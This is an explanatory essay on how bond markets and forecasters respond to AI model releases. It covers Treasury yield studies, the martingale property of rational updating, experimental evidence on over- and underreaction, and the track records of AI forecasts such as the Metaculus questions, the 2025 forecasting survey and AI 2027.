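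AI could also make government debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account (another passage gives 101). They report that yields fell nine basis points around releases, which would require only about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth. That is a much more plausible change in investors' expectations than the simple theory requires.

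But if investors thought US debt had become safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance, although five-year yields fell. Company bond yields also fell around the releases with good news, and the gap between company and Treasury yields didn't widen. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because AI news might have made companies look safer too.

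Investment figures suggest more optimistic expectations. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Their executives apparently expect very fast growth, though bond investors may not agree.

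### Open-weight models

Nearly all the models in these samples were closed: their developers kept the weights (the numbers that training produces) private. By contrast, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 24 closed models and 23 open-weight ones, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, whose weights anyone can download. The models were released between late 2022 and August 2025.

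Yields on long-term Treasuries fell by roughly ten basis points around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median open-weight one. Across all 47 models, the effect was close to zero. The difference between the two groups was more robust in further tests than the rise around open-weight releases, which in some tests was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

Growing AI capability alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because open and closed models use similar technology. Investors may care who will profit from a model. They may also expect many more firms to borrow to build on a downloadable model, which would push interest rates up. Or the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news by chance.

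Björkegren also split the releases by model quality, distance from the frontier and the direction of the Metaculus forecast, and found no consistent difference. His result for the Metaculus split conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main finding, perhaps because his sample mixes open and closed models. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases with good news, but the evidence was weaker. Splitting a few dozen events in many ways also makes it easier to find a striking difference by chance.

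### DeepSeek and share prices

The most dramatic market reaction to a model was the fall in Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia lost a record $589 billion in market value. Reporters attributed the fall to R1, which had raised doubts about how much companies needed to spend on AI.

The fall is weak evidence of when investors expected AGI. If R1 showed that companies could build strong models with fewer chips, an investor could reasonably have decided that AGI was closer and that Nvidia would earn less. A company's share price depends on its own future profits, and AI may shift profits between companies without changing overall economic growth. A chipmaker can also make large profits from AI that never becomes transformative.

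Even the price of a share in the whole economy would be hard to interpret, because faster growth can raise both profits and the interest rate that investors use to value them. Suppose a company will earn $1 per share next year and pay it all out. If profits grow by 2% a year and investors require a 6% return, the share is worth $25 (1 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)). Now suppose AI raises growth to 3%. With γ at 2, the required return rises by twice as much as growth, to 8%, and the share price falls by a fifth, to $20.

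A safe bond's price avoids this problem because its payments are fixed, so Andrews and Farboodi concentrate on bonds. They also checked the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Nvidia's share price. Apart from brief exceptions early in the windows, neither moved unusually around releases, whichever way the AGI forecast had moved.

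## How much should a forecast move when news arrives?

To tell whether forecasters or investors overreact to model releases, we need some idea of the right reaction. Probability theory provides part of the answer by limiting how a reasonable person's estimates can change over time, though it can't determine what a benchmark score implies about human extinction.

### The martingale property

A rational person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Suppose a forecaster's P(doom) is 10%. She sees an 80% chance that the next frontier model will be on trend, which would reassure her a little and lower her estimate to 9%. The other 20% of the time the model beats the trend, and her estimate must then go to 14%:

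0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%

If she thinks a surprisingly strong model would raise her estimate to 30%, her average comes to 13.2%. She should either raise her estimate to 13.2% now or revise one of the other numbers.

Someone who raises their P(doom) after impressive model releases has to lower it, if only slightly, after ordinary ones. Otherwise, they can expect it to rise over time, which means it should have started higher.

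### Carlsmith and the gut

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thought he saw people break this rule after GPT-4 came out. In his 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk", he described people who tried the new model, were impressed, and became much more worried about AI. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so much so soon. But anyone who already expects AI to get much better should be worried in advance.

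Carlsmith's explanation is that people can believe something without feeling that it's real. He had expected language models to improve fast, yet part of him was still surprised when he used the latest ones. In April 2023 he read about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think we live in a simulation, although a year earlier he would have said that somebody was very likely to build such a town.

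He illustrates the mistake with an imagined GPT-6, which a person thinks has an 80% chance of being "scary smart":

| | P(doom) if GPT-6 is scary smart | P(doom) if it isn't | Overall P(doom) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate from a distance | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Estimate using their real future reaction | 50% | 10% | 42% |

Somebody could in principle make money from this person. They agree today that, if GPT-6 is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then. When GPT-6 arrives and frightens them, they value the ticket at $50 and still have to sell it for $30. (Collecting the winnings would be a problem.)

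Carlsmith had made a similar mistake. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI were built. He soon realised that machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him far more than an 8% risk warranted, and he more than doubled his estimate.

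But a future fear isn't always a good guide. A passenger with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise her estimate of the chance of a crash now just because she knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane. Carlsmith says that whether to trust a future estimate is a judgement call, but that he usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more. The inconsistency in the table shows that at least one of the estimates is wrong, and a calmer person might fix it by lowering the 50%. Carlsmith also accepts that finding advanced AI less frightening up close would be evidence that people had worried too much beforehand.

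### A limit on changes of mind

The martingale property also limits how likely a big increase can be. If a person's probability is p, the chance that it will ever reach k times p is at most 1/k, so a doubling has at most a 50% chance and a tenfold rise at most a 10% chance. Someone at 1% who thinks there is a 60% chance of one day reaching 2% should already be above 1%, because even if their forecast falls to zero in every other case, the average is 1.2%.

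This limit is severe for very low estimates. Carlsmith applies it to the philosopher David Thorstad, who once put the risk at one in five million (he later called even that too generous, and doubts that such estimates make much sense). Someone with that estimate should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of it ever reaching 0.2%. If it rises to 1% when GPT-6 comes out, they should have given that less than a one in 50,000 chance beforehand. They can't explain the change by the model's abilities if they had expected those abilities all along.

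The same limit applies to people who are nearly sure of doom. Someone at 99.99% should expect at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

This limit is more useful for questioning a current forecast than for resisting a revision, because people who used it to reject better estimates would be stuck with their old mistakes. Carlsmith imagines someone who is badgered into giving a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, then think again and say one in 10⁴⁰, a change that the limit makes almost impossible. But the first number was never a considered view, so they had nothing to be consistent with. In such cases he recommends saying "oops" and moving to the better estimate.

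### When the direction is predictable

A rational forecaster can sometimes guess which way her next update will go. The rule only requires the average of her possible future estimates to equal her current one, so frequent small moves one way can balance rare large moves the other way, as Gregory Lewis explains in *Rational predictions often update predictably*. The forecaster in the first example expects her estimate to fall four times out of five. Some people take the rule to forbid such predictable updates, and Eliezer Yudkowsky once complained of watching other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions".

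When a question has a deadline, the forecast will often fall slightly as time passes without the event. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening each month, and the question is whether it will happen within two years. The probability starts at 21.4%. A forecaster can be 99% sure that it will fall to 20.6% after the first month. The remaining 1% is the chance that the event happens and the probability jumps to 100%.

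In Lewis's other example, which has no such deadline effect, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of winning the French presidential election. If Macron is the favourite, the next piece of news will probably favour him. It might raise his chances to 63% or lower them to 54%, and the average stays at 60% if the good news is twice as likely as the bad. If the expected good news keeps arriving, the forecast will rise steadily even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

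Carlsmith makes much the same point and concludes that people should usually expect to move towards what they now think is true. A person with a low P(doom) should therefore usually expect it to fall as evidence comes in, and if it keeps rising, something may be wrong.

Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with an exception that matters for AI. She imagines a passenger on a river boat who thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, he thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill him, so his overall risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will pass a sign after a mile. He probably won't see a sign, and his risk will then rise to 10%, though he still expects to survive.

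Someone who thinks AGI is likely and will probably be safe is in the same position. They can expect to become more worried as AGI gets closer, and then less worried once it has arrived and done no harm. But they can expect their estimate of the risk to rise only from 8% to 10%. If an on-trend model raises it to 50%, the waterfall doesn't explain the increase.

Predictable updates also make it hard to tell who was ahead of the crowd. In another of Lewis's examples, the crowd correctly gives ten events a 90% chance each, and one overconfident person gives them 99%. Nine of the events happen, and each time the crowd's forecast moves towards his. He looks prescient, but his score is worse than the crowd's (0.196 against 0.180 on the Brier scale, where lower is better), because he loses more on the one miss than he gains on the nine hits.

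### Measuring how much a forecast moves

The amount a forecast moves may be more revealing than the direction. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned the martingale property into a test of rational updating that works without knowing the right answer. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a rational person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

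For example, before the first of two fair coin tosses, the probability that both land heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| tails, heads | 25% → 0% | 0.0625 |
| tails, tails | 25% → 0% | 0.0625 |

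The four results are equally likely, and their average movement is 0.1875. No single path has exactly that much movement, but the average equals the uncertainty at the start.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a probability moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The martingale property means that q equals p on average, so the difference is zero on average.

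A person with a P(doom) of 10% has an uncertainty of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so they should expect the squares of their forecast changes to add up to 0.09 by the time the question is settled. That equals nine changes of ten percentage points (0.1² = 0.01 each) or 900 changes of one point (0.01² = 0.0001 each). Someone who goes from 10% to 20% and back after every big release would reach that total in four and a half releases.

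A person's forecasts show excess movement when they move more than the fall in uncertainty can justify. This suggests that the person overreacts to new evidence or forgets old evidence. Too little movement suggests that they underreact or cling to their first opinion. Augenblick and Rabin studied over 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have.

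But one person's record proves very little, because the equality holds only on average. A rational person's total movement can far exceed 0.09 if the evidence keeps changing direction. Their expected future movement also grows as their estimate approaches 50%, and is 0.16 at 20%. Under Augenblick and Rabin's formula, we can reject rational updating with 95% confidence for someone who starts at 10% only if their total movement exceeds 1.64, which is equivalent to 164 swings of ten points. The true threshold is probably lower, since they chose a cautious formula. No single record can show that somebody moves too little, because all the important evidence might come at the end.

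### Should P(doom) move every week?

Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that a well-calibrated person should often make small changes to their P(doom), which people sometimes treat as a sign of nerves. If an estimate starts at 50% and moves only in one-point steps, it takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. Spread over ten years, that is nearly five steps a week. Starting from 20% it takes 1,600 steps, and from 1% it takes 99. For the person at 10%, it takes 900 steps, or just under two a week over the same ten years.

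Individual paths vary widely around these averages. As a commenter replied, someone who starts at 1% has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first step, and a few extremely long paths raise the average to 99.

The same commenter objected that evidence may not come in small pieces. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance of doom, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. Their estimate would fall by about a tenth of a point each week, and they would never make a one-point update until the ten years were up or the disaster happened.

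Kwa doubts that evidence about AI is so scarce. A company first publishes benchmark scores, and some weeks later the public tries the model. Programmers then build better tools around it, and safety researchers spend months studying whether it deceives people. A model with similar abilities and downloadable weights may appear a year later, which allows more research. If he is right, launch day should account for only part of what people eventually learn from a release.

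Kwa and his critic, whom he calls Lawrence, eventually agreed that the answer depends on how evidence arrives. They thought it was unrealistic to assume that no evidence would arrive until the end, but advised against trying to update by one point every week, since worrying about individual news stories is a bad way to forecast. They also noted that superforecasters make many small updates, and that rounding these off makes their near-term forecasts worse.

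Researchers can study the habit of making frequent small updates because the questions in forecasting tournaments get settled. Atanasov and four colleagues (2021) compared forecasters' updating habits with their accuracy, using more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. Nobody can make the same comparison for P(doom), so frequent small updates might make those estimates more accurate or might be mostly noise.

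### Why median dates drift

The martingale property applies to probabilities and averages, but not to medians. AGI timelines are usually medians, so they can move in a predictable direction, and even change on average, without the forecaster making a mistake.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each coming year, if it hasn't already arrived. The table shows how her forecast changes over 2027. For simplicity, it dates an arrival in any year to the end of that year.

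| Forecast | End of 2026 | AGI doesn't arrive in 2027 (90%) | AGI arrives in 2027 (10%) | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mean date | 2036 | 2037 | 2027 | 2036 |
| median date | 2033 | 2034 | 2027 | 2033.3 |
| probability of AGI by the end of 2033 | 52% | 47% | 100% | 52% |

The mean date and the probability both follow the rule, but the median doesn't, because on average it ends up a few months later than it started. For each year that AGI doesn't arrive, the median moves a year later, much as the median for Metaculus's easier AGI question has done.

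An observer who expects a rational forecaster's median date to stay the same would therefore mistake this slippage for growing pessimism about AI progress. A forecaster whose median date hasn't moved for a year has probably seen evidence that AGI is closer than she thought, or she expected all along that the yearly chance would rise. A constant yearly chance can't explain changes bigger than the time that has passed. Over 11 years, Hans Moravec postponed his predicted date by 30 years, so he must also have changed his mind about something.

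Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't work on dates either. It relies on probabilities lying between 0% and 100%, which makes some swings too large to be reasonable, and dates have no such limits. Someone who moves their average date for AGI from 2035 to 2060 and back might be responding sensibly to evidence if they think AGI could take centuries. To judge them, a researcher would need to know how widely their forecast was spread. The simplest remedy is for forecasters to keep giving the probability of AGI by the same year.

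### Weak news and strong news

People often revise their beliefs by more or less than the theory implies they should. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) summarises two sets of findings that seem to conflict. In surveys about the economy and financial markets, forecasters mostly overreact to news, especially when forecasting the distant future. In laboratory tests, people who have to work out what a piece of evidence implies mostly underreact.

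One possible reason is that laboratory researchers nearly always used strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler therefore also tested weak evidence in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2024). They told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards with equal probability, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. The participants saw one card and stated the probability that it came from each deck.

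If a card is drawn from one of two equally likely decks, one with 55% diamonds and the other with 45%, a diamond should raise the probability of the first deck from 50% to 55%. If the decks have 90% and 10% diamonds, the probability should rise to 90%. In the 2022 version of the study, which describes 16 such strengths of evidence, people overreacted when the right answer was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. They treated very weak evidence as if it were twice as strong. On the curve that best fits their answers, people's estimate is about 56.5% when the right answer is 55%, and about 83% when it is 90%.

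Augenblick and colleagues think this happens because people can usually tell which way evidence points, but not how strong it is. When unsure, they assume it is moderately strong, so they overestimate weak evidence and underestimate strong evidence. Participants who had more practice, or who did better on a short reasoning test, made smaller errors in both directions.

The participants also misjudged when evidence was worth buying. When the decks were so similar that a card cost more than it was worth, most participants still bought at least one. When the decks differed a lot and buying three cards was the best choice, 81% bought fewer.

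Drawing cards is very different from following real news, so the researchers also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a game went on. The fans overreacted to early baskets, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets late in close games, which can decide the result. Augenblick and colleagues found similar patterns in about 260,000 sporting events on a betting market and in 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500. Using the movement test, they found that prices moved too much when the outcome was months away, but not in the last two weeks. People with a lot of money at stake therefore seem to make the same mistake, though market prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk.

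### Judging the present and forecasting the future

A second experiment shows that the wording of the question matters even when the evidence stays the same. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, told 279 people about imaginary firms. A good firm's share price grew by 100 a month on average and a bad firm's by 0, with large random variation. After seeing one month's growth, participants estimated how likely the firm was to be good and how much its price would grow the next month.

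The two answers should be the same number. If the firm has a 67% chance of being good, its expected growth is 0.67 × 100 + 0.33 × 0 = 67. The participants had seen the formula and passed a test on it, but gave very different answers:

| | Average change | Underreacted | Overreacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the firm good? | 14.3 points | 61% | 24% |
| How much will its price grow? | 32.7 points | 40% | 54% |
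| Correct answer | 23.3 points | | |

Shortcuts explain much of the gap. When asked whether the firm was good, people left their estimate unchanged 30% of the time. When asked to forecast its growth, they often treated one month's growth as proof of which kind of firm it was. In a fifth of their forecasts, they gave the average for the kind of firm that the evidence favoured, and in another 12% they repeated the latest figure. Suppose good and bad firms are equally common, the random variation is large (a standard deviation of 100), and the firm's price grows by 120. The correct forecast is 67, but the first shortcut gives 100 and the second gives 120.

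The gap between the two questions is better established than the overreaction. When Fan and colleagues left out answers that were impossible or moved in the wrong direction, people no longer overreacted on average when forecasting, but the gap remained. In another version, where participants saw only whether the price had gone up or down, they underreacted on both questions, but less when forecasting.

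### What this suggests about model releases

No one has run these experiments with AI forecasts, so applying them to model releases is speculative. But the card experiment does make numerical predictions. Its fitted curve can be applied to somebody whose P(doom) is 10%:

| New estimate that the evidence justifies | New estimate the curve predicts |
| --- | --- |
| 10.5% | 10.9% |
| 14% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 36% |

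On these figures, we would expect people to overreact to news that justifies raising a 10% forecast to less than about 16%, and to underreact to stronger news. Ordinary releases, such as a new record of the size that the Epoch index's trend predicts, carry little news, so forecasts would move too much. Each error would be small, but records are so frequent that the errors could add up to a lot of pointless movement. After a rare model that overturned most people's expectations, forecasts would move too little.

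How strong the evidence from a release is also depends on the question. A model that can suddenly do a week of programming alone is strong evidence about when companies will automate coding, but much weaker evidence about extinction by 2100. People might therefore update their coding forecasts too little and their P(doom) too much. Consistent with this, participants in the adversarial collaboration between sceptics and worriers expected that even an AI that could copy itself would narrow their disagreement only slightly.

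Fan and colleagues' result suggests that after a strong release, people may be slow to accept that AI is progressing faster, yet quick to bring forward their date for AGI. Assuming that the newest jump in ability will happen again every few months is similar to the shortcut of repeating the latest figure.

These predictions could be wrong for several reasons. Experts disagree about whether some AI news is good or bad for safety, whereas everyone in the card experiment could tell which deck a diamond favoured. People may ignore very small releases, as they seem to have done in November 2026. A release also has many features, including its score, the harness, the gap since the last model and what rivals have done. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* suggests that the pattern of weak and strong evidence can fail to hold when people neglect several features at once.

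The experiments also can't show whether a particular change in forecast, such as Eli Lifland's move to 2027 after METR's report on Anthropic, was the right size. The card experiment suggests that he should perhaps have moved further if the report was strong evidence and less far if it was weak, but it can't show how strong the report was.

How forecasts move in the weeks after a release would give some indication of whether people reacted by the right amount. If people overreact to ordinary releases, their forecasts should tend to drift back. If they underreact to major ones, their forecasts should keep moving in the original direction while people absorb the news, much as a company's share price tends to keep drifting the same way after an earnings announcement.

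## Have AI forecasts and their revisions been well calibrated?

How sensibly forecasters respond to news doesn't determine how accurate they are. Accuracy has to be checked separately, by asking whether forecasts matched what happened and whether revising them brought them closer. Nobody can check either for AGI or extinction yet, but the outcomes of many smaller forecasts about AI are now known.

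### Metaculus's record up to 2023

Forecasters often score probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens (0.3²) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7²). The overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random averages about 0.33.

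The score measures both calibration and how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones, which is harder on some subjects than on others. If half of the events in a set happen, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are no help to anyone, and beating 0.25 requires making that distinction.

In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. The community's forecasts scored 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Critics had called the community's record on AI "near chance". Metaculus responded by simulating random outcomes many times, assuming that the community's probabilities were exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the runs scored worse than 0.207. The record is therefore consistent with good calibration on hard questions, though 64 questions are too few to rule out moderate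 errors.

The same community did much better on other subjects. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) reports a community score of 0.210 for AI questions and 0.127 for questions of all kinds.

In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI. When it checked the 69 that had resolved, it found no consistent bias overall (Open Philanthropy, 2023), but only because forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, so errors on those may have little to do with AI.

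### Researchers' dates for milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with events up to 2023. The researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. They had expected AI to write the history essay in 2023, the year he thought it did.

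In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a mostly different group of researchers about the same milestones. This time nine milestones came earlier than the median date and none came later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had put the chance of AI getting there so soon below 10%. They also expected AI to become good enough to beat champion poker players in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already done so in 2019. According to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT reached five more milestones three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

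Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a specific date. They might say that a hard but not impossible problem will take about six years, whether they are asked in 2016 or in 2022. If AI solves it in 2023, the people asked in 2016 look much more accurate, though both groups reasoned in the same way. Between the two surveys, which were six years apart, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. That is about halfway between no change, which would be expected if people kept to a date, and the six-year shift expected if they always gave the same number of years.

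The dates for mathematics moved the other way. The median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top journal went from 2066 in 2016 to 2037 in 2022. AI arguably reached that milestone in 2026, so the 2022 revision corrected 29 years of a 40-year error. The 2016 survey was therefore less balanced than it looked in 2023, when nobody could tell how wrong its most distant dates were.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

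*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They made their forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The respondents were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

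Epoch AI reviewed the results. In the table, RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning problems on which a strong human solution scores 1, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, and OSWorld uses simple computer tasks. Revenue is the latest month's figure multiplied by 12. Some participants also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did.

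| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
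| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The median was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 81% of the benchmark ranges contained the result, close to the ideal 80%. But all the forecasters were predicting the same five results, so a slightly higher score on one test could have made dozens of ranges miss at once. Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, and the 81% may be based on the old result.

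Carlini (2025) found in *AI forecasting retrospective* that his readers were far too confident in their forecasts. He asked them for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. He didn't have to wait for 2027 to see the problem, because on a question about programming contests the ranges overlapped so little that no possible result could fall inside more than half of them.

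The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high partly because the test was faulty. OpenAI's later audit implies that a model could legitimately score at most about 84%. Before that audit, Epoch doubted that faulty problems had held scores down. It thought 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and different models had together solved 87% of the full set.

Old starting figures contributed to two of the biggest misses. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. It also used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, although the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. Many participants expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, and it grew almost fivefold.

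Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch counts all three as having happened, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. But OpenAI rewrote its risk framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues had concluded that this left the weapons question without a valid answer. Without that question, the score improves to 0.14, which is better than answering 50% each time.

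### Does accuracy on benchmarks favour an early date for AGI?

In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Lifland observed that participants' median date for human-level AI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts had been about right. That accuracy doesn't necessarily mean AI is on track for 2030, because participants who expected human-level AI later forecast the benchmarks slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance. The two groups may disagree about how much a benchmark score matters outside the test.

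Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament are similarly mixed. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), superforecasters by more. That is a reason to trust superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but a much weaker reason to reject their low estimate of extinction risk, which also depends on how hard it would be to kill everyone.

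Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) says that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on the institute's new panel was substantially underestimating progress.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, has published her forecasting record on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her 2025 forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and, like everyone else's, much too low on revenue. In January 2026 she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave a 20% chance.

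She graded them in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, both from the easier list. From the harder list, it had arguably done mathematics worthy of a top journal, but nobody had used it to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Two AI models helped her with the grading, and she noted that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

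### The first year of *AI 2027*

Predictions without probabilities are harder to grade. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, counts 53% of its 59 graded predictions since 2018 as correct. That would be an excellent record if the predictions were long shots but a poor one if they were near-certainties, and the percentage alone doesn't show which they were.

*AI 2027* was a scenario, so AI Futures Project graded its pace against actual progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as that AI agents would be unreliable but increasingly useful, were on schedule.

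The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with the three to nine months predicted.

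The overall pace depends on the method used to calculate it. The average of the 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project averaged categories instead of individual predictions to keep that subject from dominating. It also gave two grades for progress on METR's time horizon, because the graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as on that graph, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the underlying forecasting model.

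The speed-up of AI research got an especially low grade. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The grade therefore doesn't mainly reflect slow progress after that.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. By November, after METR's report on Anthropic, most of the group had returned to forecasting 2027.

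### Did revising the forecasts make them better?

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey for 2025 was still open, and people who answered afterwards were generally more optimistic about AI's abilities. The effect was largest on FrontierMath, where o3 had reportedly scored 24% and the previous record was 2%. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 percentage points too low before the announcement and about ten points too high after it.

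Different people answered before and after o3's score was published, and the later group was reacting to an inflated number. OpenAI's own tests had put the model at 24%, but o3's best score in Epoch's tests was closer to 19%.

Metaculus users answered many of the same questions, and Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* showed their forecasts as of November 2025. They were closer than people who had answered by January on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but further off on RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, even though having seen most of the year should have given them a large advantage. On FrontierMath, they expected 59.8% and the result was 40.7%. Some of them may have entered a forecast early in the year and never updated it.

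A larger body of evidence seems to suggest that updating makes forecasts less accurate. Open Philanthropy mentions a March 2023 analysis that found Metaculus's AI forecasts were less accurate on questions where they had moved more. Across 1,374 yes-or-no questions on all subjects, the correlation between movement and the Brier score, which is higher for less accurate forecasts, was 0.26. It was 0.28 for the 33 AI questions, but with so few questions, chance would produce a correlation that strong about one time in nine.

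Large updates may go with bad scores simply because surprising questions cause both. Suppose two events happen. The forecast for one stays at 90% throughout, so its Brier score is 0.01. The forecast for the other is 20% for half of the question's life, then rises to 90% after some news. Its score is 0.64 before the news and 0.01 after it, or 0.325 on average. The second question has a much worse score, even though the update greatly improved the forecast.

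Testing whether updating helps requires comparing each forecast with an earlier one by the same person or crowd on the same question. The Metaculus data come closest to this by comparing the community's AI forecasts at different times before questions resolved. The forecasts scored 0.254 a year before resolution, 0.240 six months before and 0.198 at the end (lower is better). This suggests that the revisions helped, but the first two scores cover only 13 and 21 questions and the last covers 46, so the questions in the final set may just have been easier.

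### Testing the AGI dates

Neither of Metaculus's main AGI questions had resolved by July 2026, so nobody can tell whether the revisions made the forecasts more accurate. But we can calculate how large the revisions were, after allowing for the passage of time.

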